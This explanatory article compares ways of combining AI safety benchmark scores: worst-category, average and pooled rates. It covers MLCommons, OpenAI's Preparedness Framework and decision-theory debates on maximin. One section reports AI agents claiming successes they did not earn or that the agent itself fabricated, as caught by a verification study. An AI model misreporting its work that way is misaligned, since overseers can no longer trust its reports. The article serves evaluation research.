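# Rating AI models by their worst harm category instead of their average

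## What a worst-category score is

A safety test for a large language model (an AI system that writes text in answer to a prompt) usually covers several kinds of harm. Researchers may check whether the model gives away personal data, writes abuse, deceives its users or treats groups of people unequally, and they report a score for each. Anyone who wants to compare two models, or decide whether to use one, then has to turn these scores into one rating. A common way is to add or average them. A worst-category score instead uses the model's lowest score as its overall rating and ignores the others.

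Statisticians who build indices that rank countries face the same problem, and some of the vocabulary comes from their work, particularly the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008).

### From responses to a rating

Test developers first divide harms into categories and any subcategories, which together form a taxonomy. They write prompts for each category and send them to the model. An automated classifier, called a judge, then labels each response safe or unsafe. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early test in which an industry consortium sent 43,090 prompts in seven categories to 13 models. The judge, LlamaGuard, flagged 27,045 of the 560,170 responses (4.8%) as unsafe.

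Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the proportion of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail, as their main or only measure. Some judges grade more finely. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a refusal 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, has two language models rate each response on a five-point scale and averages their ratings. The re-analysis in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) converted those averages into pass or fail, counting only a perfect rating from both judges as a pass. The choice between the average and the worst score therefore also arises when scoring a single response. Averaging lets a lenient judge offset a strict one, while requiring two perfect ratings means the stricter judge determines whether the response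 passes.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety score as the proportion of responses that are safe. This equals one minus the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response. A category score is the proportion of responses labelled safe within one category, so higher is better. Some tests then convert the score into a grade by comparing the model's rate of unsafe responses in that category with a reference model's. If the reference model answers 20% of the prompts unsafely and the tested model 25%, the tested model counts as 1.25 times as unsafe.

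Scores can be combined differently at each level of a test. The MLCommons team chose one rule for a single response, another for a category and a third for the whole test, where it considered using the most frequent, highest or lowest grade. A worst-category score takes the minimum only at the last step, across categories. Each category's score is still an average, so a single disastrous answer may barely affect it. One such answer among 1,000 otherwise safe answers to privacy prompts leaves the privacy score at 0.999.

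A test can also report its results separately, without combining them into one score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test of language models, does this on the grounds that no single way of combining its many results could suit everyone's preferences. *AILuminate* (2025), a later MLCommons test, is instead designed to give a single top-level grade, for non-technical people with a yes-or-no decision to make, such as whether to buy a system.

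### The formulas

Suppose a test has m categories. Category k has nₖ prompts, the judge labels uₖ of the responses unsafe, and the category score is sₖ = 1 − uₖ/nₖ. Three overall scores follow:

- minimum score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)
- category average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m
- pooled rate = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + nₘsₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

The pooled rate is the share of safe responses across all prompts. Like the category average, it is a sum-based score, meaning that it multiplies each category score by a weight and adds the results. The category average weights each of the m categories by 1/m, while the pooled rate weights each category by its share of the prompts. Neither is neutral. The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, and that using them may hide the lack of any reason for choosing them.

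The pooled rate weights each category by its share of the prompts, which can be an accident of how the test was written. In the MLCommons test, hate accounts for 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, or 63%, largely because the team filled in templates with the names of many protected groups. Suicide and self-harm has 1,810 prompts, about 4%. A model that answered all of those 1,810 prompts unsafely and every other prompt safely would have a pooled rate of 0.96, a category average of 0.86 and a minimum score of 0.

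Real figures show the same pattern with a smaller gap. For each category, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* lists the highest unsafe rate among three candidate reference models. These rates range from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes, the worst category. Their average is 1.2% when pooled over all prompts and about 1.1% when each category counts equally.

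A minimum needs no weights, but someone still has to decide whether to include each category. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), which is about whether records allow an auditor to reconstruct an AI agent's decisions, defines both a minimum and a weighted mean for a set of eight properties. The mean covers all eight, but the minimum covers only those on which the claim under audit depends, since otherwise an irrelevant gap could reduce the rating to zero.

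### Lowest safety and highest risk

The rule is the same for tests that report risk, such as an unsafe rate, where a higher number is worse. If the risk in category k is rₖ = 1 − sₖ, then the highest risk equals 1 minus the lowest safety score, and both belong to the same category. A buyer who picks the model with the lowest maximum risk therefore picks the model with the highest minimum score. Decision theorists use the term maximin for choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

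The wording can still mislead. The MLCommons grades run from "low risk" to "high risk", and the team says it takes the "lowest grade", meaning the one with the most risk.

The equivalence holds as long as the same conversion applies to every category. It may not hold when scores are relative to a reference model. A model with unsafe rates of 2% in one category and 4% in another is worst in the second. If the reference model's rates are 0.5% and 4%, the tested model is four times as unsafe as the reference in the first category and equally unsafe in the second, so the first becomes its worst.

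### Two invented models

Model A and Model B are made up, and their scores are chosen so that the two rules disagree.

| | Privacy | Toxicity | Deception | Bias | Category average | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Model A has a higher category average than model B, 0.85 to 0.81, but B has the higher minimum score, 0.80 to 0.62. A is better in three of the four categories but gives an unsafe response to 38% of the privacy prompts.

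Either model can have the higher pooled rate, depending on how many prompts each category has. If every category has the same number, the pooled rate equals the category average and A leads. If privacy has 400 of 1,000 prompts and the other three categories have 200 each, B leads by 0.808 to 0.804. B overtakes A when privacy makes up about 39% of the prompts.

Some models do have profiles like A's. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten domains of harm. Its six best models all averaged above 83%, but none responded safely to most prompts on privacy and impersonation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that take spoken input. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low unsafe rate overall but did markedly worse on psychological harm than on the other categories.

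### Compensation

A is ahead on the average because of compensation, which means that a high score in one category makes up for a low score in another. A trails B by 0.18 in privacy but leads by 0.13 in toxicity, 0.09 in deception and 0.12 in bias. Those leads add up to 0.34, which is 0.16 more than the privacy deficit, so A's average over the four categories is 0.04 higher. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, training slides for builders of country indices, calls this perfect and constant substitutability, meaning that a point gained in any category always offsets a point lost in any other.

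Giving the critical category a heavier weight makes it harder for high scores elsewhere to offset a low score there, but no set of positive weights rules this out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof that isn't specific to documents. Let w be the weight of the critical category. One system scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else, for a total of 1 − w. A second system has the same score b in every category, with b above 0 and just under 1 − w. The first system ranks higher, although it fails completely in the critical category. With ten equally weighted categories, it would get 0.90 and beat a system that scores 0.89 in every category.

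When a model is rated by its minimum score, high scores in other categories can't make up for a low one. If A's developers raise toxicity, deception and bias to a perfect 1.00, the category average rises from 0.85 to 0.905, but the minimum stays at 0.62. If they raise privacy by 0.05 instead, the average rises by little more than 0.01, while the minimum rises by the full 0.05. Improving privacy keeps raising the minimum until privacy passes 0.90, when deception becomes the worst category. B's developers reach that point much sooner. Raising privacy from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the rating by 0.01, but three categories then tie for last, and all three have to improve before the rating rises again.

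Losses go unnoticed in the same way. A could slide to 0.62 in every category and keep its rating, and it is hard to believe that the two versions are equally safe. (Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by the second-worst score, then the third-worst, and so on.)

A low score in any category included in the minimum can lower the whole rating, even if a particular user doesn't care about that category, so the minimum also shouldn't be read as "safety first". Caperna compares three options on safety and taste, with scores of 9 and 2, 1 and 10, and 5 and 5. The arithmetic mean gives the two uneven options 5.5 each, ahead of the even one at 5.0. By the minimum, the even option wins with 5, and the very safe but bland one gets 2.

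### A minimum score and a pass mark

People who distrust averages often ask for a pass mark in every category, which is easy to confuse with a minimum score. If every category has the same pass mark t, a model passes exactly when its minimum score is at least t. At a mark of 0.75, B passes and A fails. At 0.60 both pass, and at 0.85 both fail.

But a pass mark only sorts models into two groups, so it doesn't distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that misses by half the scale. The minimum score ranks them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose a pass mark. They apply four checks to recorded successes of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), including whether the agent really did the work and whether the result holds up when it runs again. They trust a success only if it passes all four checks, which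 they call "a gate, not a score". On one benchmark, 19 of 84 recorded successes passed.

Pass marks can also differ between categories, unlike a plain minimum, which treats every category the same. If the mark is 0.60 for privacy and 0.85 for the other three, A passes and B fails, even though B has the higher minimum score. Choosing the marks is difficult, and Goh and colleagues decline to name a general one because acceptable risk varies with the organisation and the use. Buyers can rank models by minimum score without choosing pass marks, but the ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough.

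The two methods can be combined. In Lonkar's framework, a system must stay within limits on critical errors to be eligible, and an ordinary weighted score may then be used to rank the eligible systems. In the example, this procedure would select A if the threshold were 0.60 in every category and B if it were 0.75.

### What has to be settled

Whether B deserves to rank above A depends on several things besides the scores. The first is whether there is a good reason to stop a high score in one harm category from making up for a low score in another. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, use an example much like Model A, with a mean of 0.79 and a minimum of 0.41 in factual accuracy. They regard the minimum as the right default where safety is critical, but they insist more firmly that testers declare which rule they use.

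A worst-category score also requires comparable scales, meaning that a given score represents the same level of safety in every category. Taking the minimum treats A's 0.62 in privacy as worse than its 0.90 in deception. That comparison may be wrong if the privacy prompts were harder or a typical privacy failure does less harm.

The rating also depends on how the taxonomy divides harms into categories. If A's privacy category were split into two categories of equal size, its score of 0.62 might become 0.84 for one and 0.40 for the other. The rating would then fall to 0.40 although the model had not changed.

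A worst-category score is also sensitive to noise. With 100 prompts per category, a score near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. B's four scores lie within 0.02 of each other, so which one is lowest could easily be due to chance.

The choice between the minimum and the average matters in practice only if it changes how real models rank. If the models that do well in one category do well in all of them, both rules will mostly put the same model first.

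## Rating schemes that have used the worst category, and those that average

MLCommons, the consortium behind the test with 43,090 prompts, rated each model by its worst category in the early version it published in April 2024. Version 1.0, launched that December, instead uses the share of unsafe responses in all categories combined. OpenAI also used to rate its models by their worst category, but its newer framework does not. Some academic leaderboards average across categories.

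### MLCommons v0.5

The tests in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* cover violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm. On each test a model gets one of five grades, from low risk to high risk. The team spent a lot of time on how to turn the rate of unsafe responses into a grade, since readers can't judge from a rate of 5% alone whether a model is dangerous. Fixed cut-offs would be easy to understand, but there was little evidence about where to put them, and some hazards would probably need stricter ones than others. The team could also have graded models by their rank among those tested, but a safe model would then get a poor grade whenever the others were safer.

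It settled on a mixture of fixed and relative thresholds. A model counts as low risk on a test if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. The other four grades depend on how its unsafe rate compares with a reference model's, which lets the thresholds differ between hazards. The reference for each test is whichever of three capable open models had the highest unsafe rate, so it can change from test to test. None of those three models can have a higher unsafe rate than the reference, so none can be rated worse than moderate risk on any test or overall.

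The team combined the seven grades into one by taking the lowest, rather than the most frequent or the highest, "to minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of the systems. It gives no other reason, and it doesn't mention averaging as an option. Averaging grades such as moderate and high would have required converting them into numbers first.

Of the 13 models, five were rated high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low. Three of the five high-risk models were high risk on every test, so using their best or most frequent grade instead of their worst would not have changed their rating. The other two did better on at least one test, so their best grade would have given them a better rating, and their most frequent grade might have. To get their rating, the four moderate-low models had to stay at or below half the reference model's unsafe rate, or within the 0.1% limit, on every one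 of the seven tests.

MLCommons' public results page for v0.5, *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, lists 14 systems instead of 13, with one more rated moderate-low.

The lowest-grade rule applied only across hazards. Each test used prompts from three imagined kinds of user (typical, malicious and vulnerable), and its unsafe rate averaged over all three. Many models responded unsafely more often to the malicious and vulnerable users. A model could therefore do much worse with vulnerable users than with typical ones and still get a good grade, if its responses to typical users brought the rate down far enough. The team expected later versions to need further rules for combining results by type of user.

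It also told readers not to use v0.5 to judge the safety of real systems, and it withheld the models' names. It warned that a good result meant only that the test had found no weaknesses. The lowest-grade rule is consistent with that caution, although the team doesn't connect the two.

### AILuminate v1.0

*AILuminate* added five hazards to the original seven: privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health and law. It also replaced the single judge with a group of judge models. It based the overall grade directly on the responses instead of comparing the hazard grades as before.

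The overall grade pools the responses from all 12 hazards and depends mostly on how the share of unsafe responses compares with the reference system's. Each hazard also gets its own grade, calculated the same way from the responses to that hazard's prompts. The overall score should be close to the average across the hazards, because MLCommons asked its suppliers to spread their prompts evenly over them, which the v0.5 team had not done.

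The five grades have new names, and some of the limits moved.

| v0.5 grade | Unsafe responses | v1.0 grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or less | Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Moderate-low risk | Up to half the reference rate | Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Moderate risk | Similar to the reference | Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Moderate-high risk | 2 to 4 times the reference rate | Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
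| High risk | More than 4 times the reference rate | Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

The team now sets the reference using the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. For each hazard and for the overall score, it uses the worse of the two results. This guarantees that at least two such systems get an overall grade of Good or better. The team expects the reference to improve over time, so an unchanged model's grade could fall in a later edition.

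The switch to pooling can raise a system's overall grade. Suppose the reference system responds unsafely to 5% of the prompts on every hazard, and each hazard has the same number of prompts. A new system responds unsafely to 1% of the prompts on each of 11 hazards and to 18% on privacy. Its pooled rate is 2.4%, less than half the reference rate, so it gets Very Good overall. Its privacy rate is 3.6 times the reference rate, which is Poor. Under the earlier lowest-grade rule, the system would get Poor overall.

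If the system gave no unsafe responses on the other 11 hazards, it could respond unsafely to 30% of the privacy prompts, six times the reference rate, and still get Very Good.

Anyone who checked the hazard grades would see the privacy grade. The team wants experts to use the hazard grades because different uses of a system carry different hazards, while the overall grade is for people who need a quick answer. But someone who relied only on the overall grade would see no sign of a privacy problem.

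The part of the AILuminate paper on grading doesn't explain why MLCommons stopped using the lowest category grade as the overall grade, or mention the old rule. It lists the aims of the new system, including a single grade for non-technical readers, but the old rule would meet that aim just as well. The improvements it suggests for later versions don't include a return to the old rule.

The paper describes one problem that would matter more for a worst-category rule than for a pooled rate. Its scoring assumes that an unsafe response belongs to the same hazard as its prompt, but a prompt meant to draw out defamation might produce a response that defames nobody and instead helps the user commit a non-violent crime. A pooled rate counts that response once, whichever hazard it belongs to, whereas moving it from one hazard to another could change the lowest grade. The paper presents this as a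 weakness of the hazard grades, but not as a reason for pooling.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for v1.0, covers 15 systems. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE all received a grade of Very Good. Comparing these results with the earlier ones can't show how much the rule change mattered, because the hazards, prompts, judges, reference systems and grade limits also changed.

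### OpenAI's highest-risk rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied a worst-category rule to the dangerous things a model can do or help someone do, rather than to how often it gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. It set out four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning the ability to act and acquire resources without human help. The risk in each category could be low, medium, high or critical.

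A rise in any one category was enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments. The company reasoned that capabilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so acting on any single rise would "err on the side of safety". This argument is somewhat more specific than the one MLCommons gave. It depends on the categories moving separately, because if they always rose together, it would hardly matter which one OpenAI watched.

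OpenAI also acknowledged that the categories probably interact, which a highest-risk rule doesn't account for. A model rated medium for both persuasion and hacking is still rated medium overall, even if the combination is worse than either alone.

OpenAI would release a model only if its overall risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. According to OpenAI (2023), high risk in any category would block a release until safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted users, brought the level back down.

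The rule decided the rating of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that a model's overall risk is the highest risk in any category, and gives these levels:

| Category | Level | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 19% of hacking tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
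| Biological threats | Low | Scored 69% on an automated test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Persuasion | Medium | AI-written text was more persuasive than human-written text in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Model autonomy | Low | Completed none of the tasks on copying itself and adapting, in 100 trials |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | |

Without persuasion, the overall risk would be low, because the other three categories are all low. The overall risk would also be low if it were set by the most common level, even with persuasion included.

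The persuasion result was borderline. OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it did better in three of the 12 comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the model's text just crossed the threshold for medium, which it had set in advance.

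OpenAI rated the model's voice low risk. In a study of more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI gave the whole category the higher of the two levels, so one borderline result, for text alone, set the rating for the entire model. This did not affect the release because OpenAI's limit allowed both low-risk and medium-risk models.

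### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list of tracked categories. The three categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations into misuse. The announcement doesn't connect the decision with GPT-4o's rating.

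Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's claim that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and calls the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He points to the old definition of critical risk, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

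A worst-category rating depends heavily on which categories the developer tracks. Removing a category never makes the rating worse, because the highest risk either falls or stays the same. An average can move in either direction. If OpenAI had dropped cybersecurity instead, GPT-4o's average risk would have gone up, because cybersecurity was one of its three low scores.

The update also dropped the low and medium levels. Each category now has two thresholds, high and critical, and the announcement mentions no overall level. OpenAI's requirements differ by category. A model that reaches high in biology and chemistry needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before release, while one that reaches high in self-improvement needs only the strong security. The company's staff couldn't tell from an overall rating of high which of these to put in place. A single category can still hold up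 a release, whatever the levels of the others.

Fortune (2025) reported that before the update, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model above medium risk. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with highly dangerous capabilities if it judged the safeguards good enough. Fortune also reported that experts were split over the changes, and that supporters liked the clearer risk categories.

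OpenAI has since reintroduced a category close to persuasion in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The first three categories each have three risk tiers, but harmful manipulation has none because OpenAI regards its approach there as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

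Anyone who wanted the highest tier across all four categories would therefore be missing one of the tiers. They would know that the overall risk was at least as high as the worst of the three known tiers, but not whether it was higher.

OpenAI is stricter when it has tested a category and the result is unclear. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Both statements give a level for one category, as the 2025 framework requires.

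### Leaderboards that average

DecodingTrust, which Boxin Wang and colleagues published in 2023, scores models from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. Its leaderboard gives each model the plain average of the eight. A model that scored 20 on privacy and 90 on everything else would get 81.25, slightly more than a model that scored 80 on all eight. Equal weights also give robustness three-eighths of the total, because the developers divided it into three.

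HELM Safety, from researchers at Stanford, averages over tests instead of harms. It takes the mean of a model's scores on five existing benchmarks: BBQ (which tests for social bias), SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, XSTest and a set of hostile prompts from the AI company Anthropic. Several of these cover many harms at once, so a benchmark's score can hide a weakness in one area even before the scores are averaged. Using the minimum instead of the mean wouldn't fix this, because it would identify the model's worst benchmark, which isn't necessarily where its worst harm lies. XSTest also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous and gives a model a lower score for refusing them, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness.

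TrustLLM, which Lichao Sun, Yue Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tested 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Its summary ranks the models separately on topics within each of these dimensions. A reader who wants one rating per model has to decide how to combine the rankings.

### A test whose developers refuse to average

The clearest recent rejection of averaging comes from outside harm testing. Sediqin and colleagues check whether an AI agent did the work, whether its result holds up over five runs, whether the benchmark's own grading program gives the same result when run again, and whether the agent's claim to have finished is true. They argue that a wrong answer, an unearned answer, a false claim and an unstable result call for different responses, and that an average would hide which of them had occurred.

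In their results, between a third and a half of the flagged tasks had failed only one of the four checks. Averaging the checks would give each of those tasks 0.75, a fairly high score for a result that may have been made up.

The agents' recorded successes also failed the checks for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol had 18 successes on the main benchmark, and 12 failed the check that the agent had earned its answer. Claude Opus 5 failed that check on only three of its 20 successes, but eight of the 20 no longer counted as successes when the researchers reran the grading program. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 successes passed every check, and the most common problem was instability, which affected 68.

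Sediqin and colleagues count missing evidence as a failure, so a success doesn't pass if they can't rerun the grading program. This lowers the results slightly, as the share of trusted successes on the main benchmark rises from 22.6% to 25.7% when they leave out the tasks they couldn't grade. The outcome also depends partly on AI judges, which help with two of the four checks. The two checks that follow fixed rules leave 34 of the 84 successes, and the other two remove 15 of those.

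Requiring a pass on every check is easier to defend here than it would be for harm categories. A success that the agent fabricated isn't a success, however stable it is, so it makes little sense to let one check compensate for another. It is less obvious that a model with a poor privacy score should get no credit for excellent scores elsewhere.

MLCommons and OpenAI both justified their worst-category rules as cautious, but neither gave evidence that the resulting ratings predicted harm better than an average would. Outsiders couldn't check this for v0.5 because they didn't know which models had received which grades. MLCommons may have had good reasons for later switching to pooling, but its paper doesn't give them, so the switch isn't evidence that using the lowest grade had worked badly.

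## Arguments for and against judging by the worst category

A cautious rule makes most sense when someone has to choose a model without knowing how people will use it. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how to make such choices.

### When nobody knows how people will use the model

Take a buyer who has the category scores of models A and B but no idea what kinds of prompt users will send. The argument for the minimum score has three premises:

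1. The buyer doesn't know what share of prompts will fall into each category.
2. People who don't know how likely different situations are should choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
3. The worst outcome for any model is that every prompt falls into its weakest category.

So the buyer should choose the model with the highest minimum score, which is B.

Premise 3 follows from arithmetic if an unsafe response does the same harm in every category. A model's overall unsafe rate is the average of its category rates, weighted by how often each category comes up, so it cannot exceed the highest category rate. Depending on what users ask, A's overall unsafe rate could range from 5% to 38%, and B's from 18% to 20%.

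Premise 2 is the maximin rule, whose modern form comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he studied how to choose a statistical procedure without knowing the true state of the world. He defined a procedure's risk as the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of collecting data, and a minimax solution as the procedure with the lowest maximum risk. This is maximin with losses in place of gains. A statistician who knows how probable each state is can minimise the average risk instead. Wald tentatively endorsed minimax for other cases, writing that it "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution".

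Wald also showed that, under general conditions, a minimax solution minimises average risk for somebody who holds the least favourable beliefs, meaning those under which even the best procedure does as badly as possible. For A and B, the least favourable belief is that every prompt will be about privacy. A buyer who picks B by the maximin rule therefore makes the same choice as one who is certain of this, which is strange because the rule is meant for buyers who don't know how people will use the model.

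*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021), a philosophy paper, lists three rules besides Wald's that don't require known probabilities. Laplace's rule treats every situation as equally likely. Savage's rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best available one in a given situation. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. The table applies all four rules to the two models. It uses four possible situations, one for each category, and in each situation every prompt falls into that category.

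| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (average score) | 0.85 | 0.81 | A |
| Wald (lowest score) | 0.62 | 0.80 | B |
| Savage (largest regret, lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.13 | B |
| Hurwicz (best and worst scores weighted equally) | 0.785 | 0.81 | B |

Laplace's rule gives the category average, so a buyer who knows nothing about how a model will be used can defend the average as well as the minimum. Hurwicz's rule also favours A if it gives the best outcome more than about 58% of the weight. Premise 2 needs more support.

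In his 1971 book on justice, the political philosopher John Rawls accepted that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, is generally a poor guide to choice under uncertainty. But he thought three conditions could make it reasonable: the person choosing has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

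Most buyers know more about the probabilities than the argument assumes. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes knows that privacy will matter a lot and that hardly anyone will ask for racist jokes. It can also run a trial and count the prompts in each category. Organisations that publish a single rating for all buyers know less, as do developers who let anyone download a model and can't see how people use it. But even they can rule out the possibility that every prompt will fall into one category.

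A buyer would probably also care about gains above the floor when the floor is 0.80. Choosing A over B cuts the unsafe rate on toxicity prompts from 18% to 5%. If the floor were 0.999, further gains might be too small to matter. But ranking by minimum score doesn't guarantee a floor that high, so a buyer who assumes that gains above the floor matter little also needs a pass mark.

Whether the worst outcomes are intolerable depends on the category. OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could do harm on a huge scale, so their worst outcomes are clearly intolerable, while a stereotype in a short story is not. Rawls's conditions therefore support a worst-category rule fairly well across catastrophic risks, where the probabilities are also very uncertain, but only weakly for an ordinary test of privacy, toxicity and bias.

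Rawls illustrated the maximin rule with three options and three possible situations. The first option pays −$700, $800 or $1,200, the second −$800, $700 or $1,400, and the third $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the others could lose money. But the third option also has the highest average, about $630 compared with about $430 for each of the others, so the example doesn't show that maximin improves on averaging.

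### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin gives sensible advice only where it nearly agrees with maximising expected utility. Maximising expected utility means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total.

Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that starts the next day. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Since the worst outcome of flying is death and the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, maximin requires staying, however unlikely a crash is. If death has a value of 0, the dull job 50 and the excellent job 100, someone who maximises expected utility would fly unless the chance of a crash were above one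 half, while someone who follows maximin would refuse even at one in a billion. Harsanyi wrote that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or get married.

Judging by the worst category ignores how rarely that category may come up. A law firm might send a model only one prompt about suicide in a million. If one model scores 0.79 on suicide and 1.00 on everything else, and another scores 0.80 in every category, the second has the higher minimum. The firm would still be foolish to choose it, because it would give about 200,000 unsafe responses per million prompts, while the first would give one in roughly five million.

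Rawls anticipated a version of this problem. He conceded that, under his principle, a billion-dollar gain for the well-off could depend on whether the poorest gained or lost a penny. He replied that such cases don't arise in practice, because in a society with just institutions the prospects of the worst-off rise along with everyone else's. Harm categories aren't linked in this way, and the best models in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* still did badly on privacy.

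Harsanyi's other examples concerned fairness between people. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months of life. If the worst-off person has absolute priority, the doctor must treat the cancer patient.

Harsanyi wrote the paper in 1973, and Rawls answered it before it was published. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and said his reasons for the first were independent of the second. He also replied to the medical example, in a line that Harsanyi quotes, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which doesn't apply to how doctors treat their patients.

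In a postscript, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that a whole country could face the doctor's choice, if it had to decide whether medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people it takes before a different morality applies.

Harsanyi seems to have the stronger argument, but neither his view nor Rawls's supports using maximin to rate AI models. Harsanyi holds that maximin is a bad basic principle at any scale, and Rawls applies it only to the basic institutions of a society, which don't include chatbot ratings.

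Harsanyi still thought economists could use maximin as an approximation in work on topics such as income tax, because they could then avoid detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. A minimum score is similarly convenient, since testers can calculate it without estimating how often each category comes up. Its accuracy as an approximation depends on how often it disagrees with an average over real use.

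### Users who look for the weakest category

In the argument from ignorance, the mix of prompts is a matter of luck. But some users choose their prompts to do harm, and a model's weakest category may be their obvious target.

Write hₖ for the unsafe rate in category k, which is 1 minus the category score, and qₖ for the share of prompts that fall into that category. Let Sₖ be the severity, meaning the harm that one unsafe response does. (The capital letter is to avoid confusion with the category score sₖ.) Then:

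- expected harm per prompt from ordinary users = q₁S₁h₁ + q₂S₂h₂ + … + qₘSₘhₘ, or Σ qₖSₖhₖ
- expected harm per prompt from a misuser who picks the category = max(S₁h₁, S₂h₂, …, Sₘhₘ)

Expected harm from ordinary use is a sum across categories, but a deliberate misuser can choose the category where expected harm is highest. If severity is the same in every category, that is the one with the highest unsafe rate, and so the lowest score. The model with the higher minimum score then allows less expected harm per attempt by such a misuser. With a severity of 1 in every category, the expected harm per attempt is 0.38 for A and 0.20 for B.

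Harsanyi's objection is much weaker here. The Chicago job looks attractive because planes rarely crash, whereas a misuser seeks out the worst case. But the argument for judging by the worst category depends on three other assumptions that may be false: that all categories are equally severe, that they all take the same effort, and that misusers don't mind which kind of harm they do.

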